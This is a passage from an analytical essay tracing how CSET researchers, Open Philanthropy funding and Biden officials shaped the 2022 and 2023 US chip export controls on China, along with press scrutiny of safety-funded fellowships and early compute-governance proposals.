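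Some evidence suggests that the chip researchers thought about safety more than their chip papers show. Khan also worked with researchers at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI on *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung et al., 2021), a survey of how the US government could shape AI research and use. Its acknowledgements include Matheny, Toner, Flynn and Luke Muehlhauser, who handled Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants. The people behind the chip papers clearly belonged to a circle that thought about steering AI as a whole. They may have written about weapons and human rights because officials would act on those arguments, or because they found those arguments sufficient. Either way, an official who read only the chip papers would have learned much more about holding China back than about making AI safe.

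### Accidents and Chinese weakness

CSET published its advice on AI safety separately. In March 2021 Tim Rudner and Helen Toner began a series of primers for policymakers. The first primers explained robustness (whether a system keeps working in unfamiliar conditions) and interpretability (whether people can understand how it reaches its outputs). A later one explained specification (getting a system to pursue what its designers actually want). In July Zachary Arnold and Toner wrote about AI accidents as an emerging threat and recommended sharing information about failures, funding safety research and working with other countries. This was close to what Open Philanthropy had said in 2019 that it wanted from CSET.

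CSET also took the warning to Congress. In consultation with Representatives Robin Kelly and Will Hurd, the Bipartisan Policy Center and CSET wrote a paper meant to guide national strategy. They shared the safety donors' worry about racing and cautioned that competitive pressure to deploy "untested and poorly understood systems" could cause accidents and unintended escalation.

Other CSET research undercut alarming claims about China. In December 2019 Ashwin Acharya and Arnold estimated that the Chinese government spent a few billion dollars a year on AI research, not the tens of billions that some people in Washington had cited. Khan and colleagues, who studied the chip supply chain, estimated that SMIC had 0.2 per cent of world capacity for logic chips at 16 nm and below. They also judged a Chinese state media report of a breakthrough in lithography "likely not credible".

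Findings of Chinese weakness could also support the case for controls, since equipment controls could work only because China was so far behind in equipment. A reader who learned that America had a comfortable lead might conclude that there was time to be careful, or that this was the moment to press the advantage. Khan and Flynn drew the second conclusion. Counting CSET's titles would not show which way the centre leaned, because many of its papers belong to neither side. In *Agile Alliances*, chokepoints were only one initiative in ten.

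### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise on AI for defence and security. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Matheny was one of its 15 commissioners while running CSET. The commission and CSET were therefore not independent of each other when they gave similar advice.

The order of events makes it hard to say who influenced whom. The commission's interim report came out in November 2019, a month before Khan's first brief on chips. According to the law firm MassPoint PLLC, the commission was already recommending export controls to protect American and allied advantages in hardware, "in particular in semiconductor manufacturing equipment". It therefore cannot have taken the idea from CSET's published chip papers. Matheny or his staff could have suggested it in person,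 or officials and industry experts could have come up with it independently.

People concerned with catastrophic risk also reached the commission in other ways. In September 2020 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI jointly sent it *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020), which gave advice for its final report.

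The final report appeared in March 2021. The commissioners wrote, in a passage quoted by American Compass (2022), that the United States was "almost entirely reliant on foreign sources" for producing the most advanced chips. They advised the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking and to keep several domestic sources of advanced chips. They also wanted the Netherlands and Japan to join in presumptively denying licenses to export EUV and argon fluoride immersion machines to China. These were the two types at the top of Khan's list.

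The commission's minimum lead of two generations meant roughly four years, because new nodes had been arriving about every two years. TSMC and Samsung were already three generations ahead of SMIC. Intel, the most advanced American chipmaker, was making chips comparable to TSMC's 7 nm ones, which put it exactly two generations ahead, but it had delayed its next node to 2022 or 2023. A target defined as a lead also left China room to improve, as long as the leaders improved as fast. Khan and Flynn's plan was harsher, since they expected China's existing advanced fabs to wear out and possibly close.

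## 2021 and 2022: How much the research shaped the chip controls

In 2021 Matheny, Chhabra, Buchanan and Khan left CSET for the Biden administration. On 7 October 2022 the administration's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that cut China off from the chipmaking machines Khan had wanted to withhold. The rule also covered the AI chips that he had wanted to keep selling to China.

Two sets of interviews describe how this came about. In September 2025, Noah Berman and Eliot Chen of The Wire China drew on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials from the Biden administration and both Trump administrations. Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia interviewed 33 former Biden officials for a 2026 study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Carnegie has received Open Philanthropy money for a different project. The two accounts agree on most points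 but are not fully independent, because the Carnegie study cites the Wire China article for some of its claims about CSET and thanks Chhabra in its acknowledgements. Chivvis and Hsia also caution that the officials they interviewed may have exaggerated their own roles.

### From CSET to the White House

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told Schneider in *Jake Sullivan*, an interview for the newsletter ChinaTalk, that he had set up a directorate for technology and national security. The directorate was part of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy staff, and Chhabra became its senior director. Matheny held three White House posts at once, including deputy director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to The Wire China's *Jason Matheny on Tech National Security and China* (2024). Chris McGuire, who also joined the NSC team,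 had never worked at CSET but had led research at the National Security Commission on AI while on loan from the State Department.

According to The Wire China, the group already had instructions during Biden's transition to begin work on controls for chipmaking equipment. McGuire, Chhabra and the NSC's international economics staff then worked out which steps in the supply chain the United States could block and which legal powers it could use. They also extended the plan to AI chips. By the summer of 2021, a committee of the most senior national security officials had approved the approach in an internal strategy paper, and a first set of controls was ready late that year.

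Issuing the controls took most of another year. The agencies agreed that there should be controls but disagreed about how strict they should be. The NSC, the Pentagon and the State and Energy Departments wanted stricter controls, while the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative were more doubtful. Treasury officials thought China would catch up whatever Washington did. They preferred to keep it dependent on American technology, because they thought denying it the best chips would push Beijing to build its own industry.

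Khan and Flynn had made much the same argument in 2020, so CSET's published advice on AI chips was closer to the position that lost. Khan himself, however, helped design the controls that were adopted.

Biden backed the NSC. He told his staff to keep the chip controls narrow, with phrases like "use a scalpel", but four people told The Wire China that his instruction on broader economic and technological competition with China was "Go for the jugular." He had approved the controls by early 2022, but talks with Japan and the Netherlands were going slowly. Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, its most powerful chip yet, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it.

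On 2 August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and China responded with missile launches and naval exercises around the island. Former officials told both sets of interviewers that this made it easier to go ahead with the controls, though one added that they were not a response to the exercises. On 26 August the administration privately told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. It issued the full rule six weeks later without the allies, and Japan and the Netherlands agreed to join in January 2023.

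### What the rule blocked

Gregory Allen's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published by CSIS four days after the rule, divides it into four parts that support each other. The rule stopped China from buying the best AI chips. It also barred foreign factories that used American technology from making such chips to Chinese firms' designs. It restricted American machines for advanced chipmaking, so Chinese firms could not make the chips at home. Finally, it restricted American parts for those machines, so China could not easily build its own.

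For ordinary processors, the machine controls applied to factories making chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, the narrowest of the cutoffs Khan had compared in January 2021. Khan may well have influenced that choice, but any engineer might have chosen the same cutoff, because 16 nm is roughly where the industry switched to a new, three-dimensional kind of transistor.

The machine controls went further than the national security commission's goal of a two-generation lead. Allen pointed out that the rule denied even older American equipment to the factory where SMIC made its 14 nm chips, and that the United States was therefore trying to push Chinese chipmaking below its existing level. Khan and Flynn had expected their own plan to have this effect. The rule's machine controls were close to what CSET had published.

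### How the rule identifies a chip

A rule that named products would be easy to evade, since a company can alter a chip slightly and give it a new name. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) therefore defined a restricted chip by two measurements, and a chip had to meet both:

- **Arithmetic.** Take the chip's top speed in trillions of operations a second and multiply it by the number of bits in each operation. The result must be 4,800 or more.
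- **Links.** The chip must be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips, leaving out ordinary working memory.

Multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. A chip can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, because each is simpler. With speed counted in trillions of operations per second, 300 at 16 bits and 600 at 8 bits both come to 4,800. If a chip works at several levels of precision, the highest product counts.

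Nvidia's A100 performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, just over the arithmetic limit, and the chip's links ran at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the other limit. BIS seems to have set both limits with this chip in mind. The link limit was meant to exempt products like video game consoles, whose powerful chips work alone. Chips that train a large AI model together must constantly exchange results.

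The link test was also the rule's weak point. Nvidia soon offered China the A800, which computed as fast as the A100 but had slower links, at 400 gigabytes a second. It met only one of the rule's two conditions, so Nvidia could sell it without a licence. Nvidia modified the H100 in a similar way to make the H800.

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link test. Any chip sold for data centres with a total of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, however slow its links. BIS also added a test of *performance density*, which is the arithmetic total divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a company could have sold smaller chips that each stayed under 4,800, and the buyer could have joined them together. The limits, most of which Export Compliance Daily set out at the time, were:

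- a total of 4,800 or more, at any density;
- a total of 1,600 or more, with a density of 5.92 or more;
- a total from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92;
- a total of 1,600 or more, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The A100 has an area of about 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.0. A chip with half the area and half the speed would have the same density, so the second limit would cover it. The table shows how both rules apply to four data-centre chips, two of them hypothetical.

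| Chip | Arithmetic total | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Allowed | Restricted |
| Half-size A100 | 2,496 | 600 | 6.0 | Allowed | Restricted |
| Large, slow chip of 800 mm² | 2,300 | 900 | 2.9 | Allowed | Allowed |

The last row shows that the rules still allowed chips that were slow at arithmetic for their size, even if they had excellent links and memory, which matter a great deal for running a finished model. Nvidia could sell one such chip, the H20, to China without a licence until 2025.

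The 2023 rule also covered more countries, to make it harder for chips to reach China through a neighbour, and it covered foreign offices of companies headquartered in China.

In December 2024 BIS restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside an AI processor and supplies it with data very quickly. China could make some AI processors of its own but relied on foreign suppliers for this memory. BIS also extended American jurisdiction to more chipmaking equipment made abroad, with exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands. These measures did not stop sales of the H20, though former Biden officials told The Wire China that they would eventually have banned it.

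### Why officials wanted the controls

BIS gave military and human rights reasons for the controls. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, to speed up military decisions, and to track its citizens. It did not mention AI accidents or loss of control. *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022), the briefing to industry by the official in charge of export administration, repeated these reasons. It quoted the national security commission on the military value of AI and Sullivan's new aim of keeping "as large of a lead as possible".

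Sullivan had announced that aim in September 2022, when he said it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead. According to the Carnegie Endowment study, NSC officials believed that AI improved steadily with computing power, so an early restriction would have large effects later. They also thought China could match a few new chips by combining many older ones, which would make a two-generation lead worth little.

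It is harder to tell how much artificial general intelligence (AGI) mattered. According to the Carnegie study, Biden officials saw the restrictions as essential to winning the race to AGI. However, the endnote for that sentence names an official summary of a meeting between Biden and Xi Jinping, gives the web address of an AGI explainer by the consultancy McKinsey, and cites no interview.

Two other articles offer some better support. The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* reports that Sullivan organised a planning exercise in 2022 on how an AI arms race with China might go, with the arrival of AGI among the possible outcomes. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), he said that even before ChatGPT his team was convinced that AI would "transform basically everything". But according to Transformer, key officials grew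 more concerned with AGI after ChatGPT's release, which was almost two months after the rule.

It seems likely that some officials believed in 2022 that AGI was close, a stronger view than believing that AI will change everything, while most came to it later. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that senior officials said privately that every move was meant to keep China from winning in AI, and that nothing else mattered. That describes the mood in the administration's last weeks, so it is weak evidence about 2021.

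One reported motive for the chip controls was close to the safety donors' concerns. In May 2023 The Japan Times described a "second agenda: arms control" at the Pentagon and the NSC. The reasoning was that without the chips, the Chinese military might develop AI weapons more slowly, which would give governments time to agree on rules. The dangers the article listed included computers that lock out their makers. If officials really thought this way, the controls were partly a safety measure from the start. But the rule lacked two things one might expect if arms control had been a main purpose: something for China in return for accepting limits, and conditions under which the controls would end.

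Outsiders who doubt the stated reasons for the controls disagree about the real ones. Dean Ball, a lead writer of the second Trump administration's AI plan, told The Wire China that the military rationale was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves" and that the real aim was economic competition. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls to people who wanted American companies to reach AGI first and who believed in governing AI through compute. The rule only partly supports this second explanation, because it restricted who could buy chips but did not require anyone, in China or America, to report what they trained on them.

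Sullivan told Schneider that the administration had considered Chinese retaliation before it acted. He discussed economic retaliation, mainly a cut in exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. Like Khan, he did not mention the risk-taking that the race models predict from a laggard.

### Whether Washington would have done it anyway

Some controls would very likely have happened without CSET. The first Trump administration put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, but this did little at first because companies could supply Huawei from outside the United States. In 2020 the administration closed that gap by using the *foreign direct product rule*, its power over foreign-made goods, to stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips. It also blacklisted SMIC and pressed the Netherlands to stop selling China the most advanced lithography machines. Sullivan said in The Wire China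 that Trump had "pioneered this kind of choke point technology restriction".

By January 2021, the target and the legal method were in place, along with support from both parties in Congress. Even the Treasury accepted that there should be some controls. McGuire told The Wire China that the analysts had found a chokepoint and that the Trump administration had shown the government had the tools to use it.

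These particular controls were less certain. They went beyond Trump's because they applied to all of China rather than to named companies. The ban on AI chips for all Chinese buyers surprised even specialists. Doug O'Laughlin, president of the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis, called it "a strangling".

A weaker NSC team might have produced looser controls, judging by a later dispute inside the government. In 2023 the Commerce Department, which writes the rules, proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip that one official described as "basically equivalent" to the A800, and the White House and three other agencies refused. Left to itself, Commerce would probably have restricted chipmaking machines and the very best chips, but allowed slightly worse chips.

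Former officials most often name Chhabra as the decisive figure. Several told The Wire China that he was a key architect of the controls and got the departments to cooperate. A former Commerce official said that Chhabra's group had "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go" under existing law. Allen, who has no obvious reason to overpraise CSET, a rival think tank, called it and the national security commission the two most influential institutions outside government on this question.

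There are three reasons not to give CSET all the credit or all the blame. First, McGuire did much of the same work as Chhabra and came through the State Department and the commission rather than CSET, although Matheny was one of the commissioners. Second, Sullivan and Biden had strong views of their own, and Sullivan chose to build the directorate and staff it with people who agreed with him. Third, CSET was not alone in believing that compute decides who leads in AI. The leading AI companies, which the NSC consulted informally, were spending heavily because they believed it too.

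Allen's article might look like evidence that others had reached the same conclusion independently. He argued that it was no longer practical to sell chips to Chinese companies while refusing them to the Chinese military. The Obama administration had tried this in 2015, when it stopped Intel from selling its best processors to a Chinese military university, but the university obtained them through shell companies and kept building supercomputers with them.

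This is a serious objection to Khan's original plan, which depended on telling military buyers from civilian ones, and it may be why the administration abandoned that plan. But Allen was explaining an existing rule. Earlier work at CSIS had warned against broad restrictions, so his article does not show that CSIS would have proposed a ban if the White House had not imposed one.

As a rough judgement, there was perhaps a nine in ten chance that Washington would have tightened controls on chipmaking machines during Biden's term even without CSET. But the chance that it would have banned sales of the best AI chips to all Chinese buyers as early as October 2022 was probably less than even. The date also matters, because Chinese companies would have used any delay to stockpile H100s.

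If these guesses are about right, CSET had little effect on whether the United States restricted China's chip industry, but a large effect on how soon and how completely it restricted China's access to AI chips. CSET's papers don't explain the larger effect, because they had recommended something else. The Wire China describes them as calls to control the flow of both chips and equipment, which is only loosely true. CSET's effect came mostly through the people it sent into government, who knew the supply chain in detail and were willing to go further than they had in print.

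An even smaller share of the effect is due to Open Philanthropy's money, because some of these people would have had influence anyway. Matheny was a senior official before he founded CSET, and he had left the White House by the time the rule came out. Chhabra had already served on the NSC staff under Barack Obama. The grants probably mattered most for Khan, who built his public expertise on chips during two years of foundation-funded work at CSET and then used it to help design the controls.

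## 2023 and early 2024: The press examines safety money in Washington

The former officials' accounts of the October 2022 rule did not come out until 2025 and 2026, so reporters who looked into Open Philanthropy's Washington network in 2023 relied mainly on grant records, staff biographies and a few leaks. Most focused on how the United States would regulate its own AI companies. The main exception was Jacobin, a socialist magazine, which accused the network of stirring up hostility to China.

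### Politico on the Horizon fellows

On 13 October 2023 Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require licences for AI companies. Horizon and Open Philanthropy disputed what the placements meant but did not deny them.

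Bordelon's sources complained first about a fixation on distant dangers. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that lawmakers would neglect the bias, misinformation and loss of privacy that existing systems caused. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the catastrophic risks "speculative science fiction". Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, replied in a later Politico article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley* (2023), that there is little data on catastrophes because they have not happened yet. He said people had also called the foundation's work on pandemics speculative before COVID.

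Raji also expected licensing to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, because a rich company can get a licence more easily than a start-up. Both companies had ties to Open Philanthropy. The foundation had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the foundation's AI governance grants, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president.

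Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, told Bordelon that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work, that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and that the proposed rules would burden only companies building the most powerful models. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. The companies that supposedly stood to benefit disagreed about licensing. OpenAI's Sam Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

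Bordelon showed that the ties existed, but not that anyone supported licensing in order to profit from it. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, offered the simpler explanation that many in the movement think a few closely watched companies are safer than a large number of them. That belief could lead to the rules the critics feared even if no one was motivated by greed.

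Secrecy was the other complaint. Venkatasubramanian called the influence "all kind of hidden", and Lazzaro (2023) went further in a Fortune newsletter, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, and called it covert. That is too strong, since Open Philanthropy published its grants and Bordelon found some of the fellows on Horizon's own website. But Levine would not say how much the foundation had spent on fellows since its first grant, and Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. Both organisations denied screening applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. In an August 2022 document, however, Open Philanthropy had said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but added that it valued ideological diversity.

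The best evidence of secrecy is an April 2023 email from Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND researcher who had worked with Jason Matheny in the Biden White House. Alstott sent a detailed licensing proposal to members of another donor's policy network, claimed to have shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and asked the recipients to keep the document and its authorship "off the public internet". RAND confirmed the email to Bordelon and said the proposal was not final.

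*DC vs. Silicon Valley* also includes direct testimony that the foundation's money changed what people studied. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher, said that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed staff to present issues as catastrophic to win more Open Philanthropy grants. The centre replied that its work on large-scale biological threats "long predated" the first grant. Connell's account is not evidence about CSET's chip papers, but a critic of those papers would need similar evidence that funding had influenced them.

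This coverage hardly mentions China. Bordelon's October article does not mention it at all. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* lists the policies that effective altruists and their allies were promoting: reporting rules, licensing, limits on open-source models, controls on mixing AI with biotechnology, and a pause. The list omits export controls, even though the chip rule was more than a year old and several of its designers had come from CSET. In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (2023), Louise Matsakis of Semafor reported that some of the new policy groups wanted tighter limits on chip exports to China, but did not say which groups.

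Effective altruists disagreed about the Politico coverage. Some thought Bordelon demanded less evidence from the movement's critics than from its defenders. Others found the questions about the foundation's links to AI companies reasonable.

### RAND and Biden's executive order

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers of powerful systems to report to the government. Six weeks later, Politico published Bordelon's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role in Biden's AI order* (2023), which described RAND researchers as "a driving force" behind those requirements. Politico relied on an AI researcher and a recording of an internal RAND meeting. RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday acknowledged that RAND staff had helped draft the order and presented this as part of RAND's ordinary work of sharing research with policymakers.

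The researcher told Politico that RAND had gone beyond helping the White House with its own priorities. It had been the "initial recommender for key provisions", the researcher said, and so had become an "influence operation". At an all-staff meeting that October, a RAND employee also worried that the connection with Open Philanthropy might damage RAND's reputation for objectivity, according to CryptoRank's *RAND's role in shaping Biden's AI policy*, a summary of the same reporting.

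This is stronger evidence of influence than anything Bordelon found about Horizon, because RAND admitted the main fact. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) later published a letter to Matheny in which Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, wrote that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's Senate testimony of September 2023. Alstott may already have known what was in the draft when he testified, so the match is weaker evidence of influence than it seems.

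A RAND spokesperson later told Fox News, for *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, that Matheny, RAND's chief executive, had "no role" in crafting the order and that RAND's researchers had answered requests from policymakers. This may be literally true, but it is in tension with what Matheny told staff in October 2023 about RAND's influence on export controls. According to the Washington Examiner, he also credited RAND's analyses with helping to shape an important White House action due the following week.

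Matheny's remark is also the most direct claim that RAND's work affected policy towards China. He was probably talking about the October 2023 revision of the chip rule. The earliest RAND gift in the funder's records dates from April 2023, six months after the original rule, so the foundation's money could have helped RAND influence only the revision.

Members of Congress soon questioned another connection with RAND. The executive order assigned the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency in the Commerce Department, to set up an AI Safety Institute. On 2 November NIST staff told House Science Committee staff that they planned to give research grants to two outside groups, with no apparent competition. Six members from both parties objected in a letter to NIST on 14 December. According to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant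 funding* (2023), they complained that findings in AI safety research were "often self-referential" and that researchers disagreed about basic definitions.

The committee members did not name either group in their letter. Two anonymous sources in Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* (2023) identified one as RAND and said the committee disliked its ties to Open Philanthropy. The members themselves had written about open competition and scientific quality, though they cited a RAND report on AI and biosecurity as an example of work without academic peer review. NIST replied that it had not decided anything and was exploring a competitive process.

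### How outsiders can lawfully pay government staff

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a federal agency borrow someone from a university or nonprofit for a limited time. The expert keeps their old job, and that employer may keep paying their salary. Congress meant the law mainly to strengthen state and local government, but *Governing by Assignment* (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024) shows that federal agencies now use it to get experts they cannot easily hire. In 2022 people on such assignments filled nearly one in eight full-time posts at the National Science Foundation. The practice was controversial before anyone wrote about Horizon. In January 2023 Senator Chuck Grassley began a review of it after Politico reported that Eric Schmidt was helping to fund dozens of jobs in the Biden administration.

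Most federal ethics rules apply to these experts as they do to other employees. They may not work on a matter in which they or their home employer have a financial interest. Cui and colleagues explain that this ban covers decisions about particular parties or a small, identifiable group, such as a grant or contract, but generally not broad policy. A nonprofit that wants stricter AI regulation because it fears a catastrophe does not have the kind of financial interest the law forbids, so the law barely applies to the situation that Horizon's critics described.

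Central oversight is also limited. Since 1997, OPM, the federal personnel office, has let each agency decide which outside organisations qualify, and agencies no longer have to send OPM their agreements.

Politico cited the 1970 act for congressional fellows as well, but Cui and colleagues describe it as a route into federal agencies. The House Ethics Committee generally forbids members to accept staff paid by outsiders. It makes an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow and do not give "undue advantage to special interest groups". The sponsor should have no affiliation with the office and be willing to declare its sponsorship in writing.

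Bordelon quoted two ethics experts who had concerns about the fellowship, though neither called it illegal. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests, or draft bills on subjects where their backers stand to gain. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected to the use of an intermediary. He thought it looked like an attempt to mask the link to Open Philanthropy, and compared it to a pro-Israel lobby paying foreign policy fellows through a seemingly independent foundation.

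Fuller disclosure would resolve Skaggs's objection. Stretton's would be harder to satisfy, because organisations that sponsor technology fellows usually care about technology policy. Stretton also described the AI industry as "inserting its staffers into Congress", which treats a foundation with ties to AI companies as if it were one.

Zwetsloot answered that Horizon pursued no policy goals and did not direct fellows to particular offices. He said he hoped government would one day have enough experts of its own to make such programmes unnecessary. RAND pointed to strict rules against funder influence, and CSET said it had "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations. These replies address the charge that donors dictated results, but not the possibility that donors chose people who already agreed with them and so had no need to dictate anything.

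### Jacobin's charge about China

Five months before Bordelon's first article, Jacob Davis made a different accusation in Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023). Longtermists believe improving the far future is a key moral priority, and many are effective altruists who worry about AI. Davis wrote that public documents showed longtermists were "key players" in the October 2022 chip controls, which other commentators attributed to protectionism and ordinary hostility to China.

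In February 2024, Davis went further in Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, writing that the rule "gave every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET. As evidence, he cited White House officials who could decide the rule's contents and had come from CSET, where they had written and spoken about using export rules to slow China's progress in AI.

Davis was right that former CSET staff had helped design the controls, and his first article came out more than two years before The Wire China's interviews confirmed it. But the rule did not closely follow the papers, which had favoured selling China AI chips for civilian use. The officials also no longer worked for CSET; they answered to Sullivan and Biden, who wanted strict controls themselves.

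The evidence about motive is weaker still. Davis attributed the policy to fear of advanced AI in the hands of authoritarian governments. The CSET papers discussed authoritarian surveillance and military power, as any security analyst might, but said almost nothing about people losing control of AI. Matheny had talked openly about putting effective altruists into government. According to Fox News, he said at one of the movement's events in 2017 that even "fairly junior positions" could have great influence. That supports the idea of a deliberate effort to place people, but the remarks Fox News quotes are not about China.

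In a discussion called *[Linkpost] Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, readers on the Effective Altruism Forum argued over the first article. According to the opening post, Davis counted Eric Schmidt among the leading longtermists, along with Carrick Flynn and people at CSET and RAND. One commenter objected that Schmidt had never espoused longtermism and saw AI as a dangerous technology that America should develop before its competitors did, much as others had seen the nuclear bomb.

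Another reader defended the label, noting that Schmidt had spoken about existential risk from AI and claiming that he had funded Flynn's run for Congress through a political committee called Future Forward. The objector replied that the article Jacobin linked to reported only a donation to Future Forward, apparently meant to defeat Donald Trump. A third reader thought the label mattered less than the results, and that it counted against longtermist ideas if people who took them up kept doing harm. The objector accepted that longtermists might do harm but denied that this made Schmidt a longtermist.

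On this evidence the objector was right. Schmidt's motives matter because he chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which was recommending controls on chipmaking equipment before CSET published its first chip paper. If he was a longtermist, the movement was behind both the commission and CSET, the two outside bodies that did most to promote controls. If he was not, the commission shows that people with conventional security motives were already moving toward controls, although Matheny also sat on it.

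One forum commenter also disputed Jacobin's claim that the controls had devastated supply chains, pointing out that China had perhaps a tenth of the chip market and that most factories elsewhere were running well below capacity. But the commenter agreed that CSET had been "a major contributor" to the controls, and found the increased tension with China "fairly concerning". So at least some people inside the movement accepted Davis's main factual claim and disagreed about whether the controls were a good idea.

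Jacobin has since shifted its criticism to Silicon Valley companies. *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026) argues that they use fear of China as "a convenient shield" against regulation.

### What later reporting added

In July 2024, Senator Ted Cruz asked four federal agencies about AI staff paid from outside the government. In the Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin. Officials*, he claimed that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of AI fellows at the National Security Council, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department. He concluded that large AI companies were shaping policy "from the inside".

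The Washington Examiner found a more specific connection to China policy in November 2025. By then, Nvidia and the White House adviser David Sacks were also attacking supporters of export controls. According to Horizon's profiles, one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee had done work "supporting export controls". Another had worked at BIS and studied whether export controls could reduce combined risks from AI and biology. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a third fellow, had introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape it.

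Horizon replied that host offices alone decide what fellows work on. It had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and a source close to the institute said that some fellows were sceptical of export controls. Open Philanthropy made its first grant for the fellowship in January 2022, when the National Security Council already had a first set of controls ready. So fellows did not design the policy, though they may have helped to defend, enforce or extend it.

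The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) covered Ben Buchanan's move from CSET to the White House. Government records showed that Matheny had used the 1970 act to bring Buchanan in to help with AI policy. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it every month, so the money came from the public rather than from Moskovitz.

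The records cover hiring and pay, so they cannot fully support the headline. The article cautions that ties to CSET do not mean the think tank or its donors dictated anyone's views, since donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied" with the ethics rules and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also said he had worked his entire career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. If so, his views on China predated CSET, and the foundation's money may have given him a better platform without changing his mind. Neither Examiner article identifies a decision on China that would have gone differently without a Horizon fellow or a recruit from CSET.

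## 2023 to January 2025: Chip controls become a proposed tool of safety regulation

The October 2022 rule restricted who could buy AI chips but did not limit what developers could train on the chips they had. Over the next two years, researchers and officials proposed using control over chips to oversee AI development itself, in the United States as well as abroad. An executive order and a worldwide export rule put parts of this idea into law. The second Trump administration dropped both within four months of taking office.

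### The theory of compute governance

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) set out the idea most fully. Five of its 19 authors worked at OpenAI and four at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Open Philanthropy has funded. The paper described possible policies without endorsing a programme, and its authors disagreed about which policies would be desirable.

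A developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. The authors thought compute was the easiest of these to govern, for four reasons:

- Governments can detect it. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling. An owner might hide one underground, though, and finding a data centre doesn't reveal what is running inside.
- Owners can exclude people from it. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, but nobody can recall an algorithm after publication. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method and failed.
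- Regulators can measure it. Chips have known speeds and anyone can count them, while there is no good measure of a researcher's talent.
- Few firms make it. Nvidia designs over 90 per cent of the graphics chips in data centres, and TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones.

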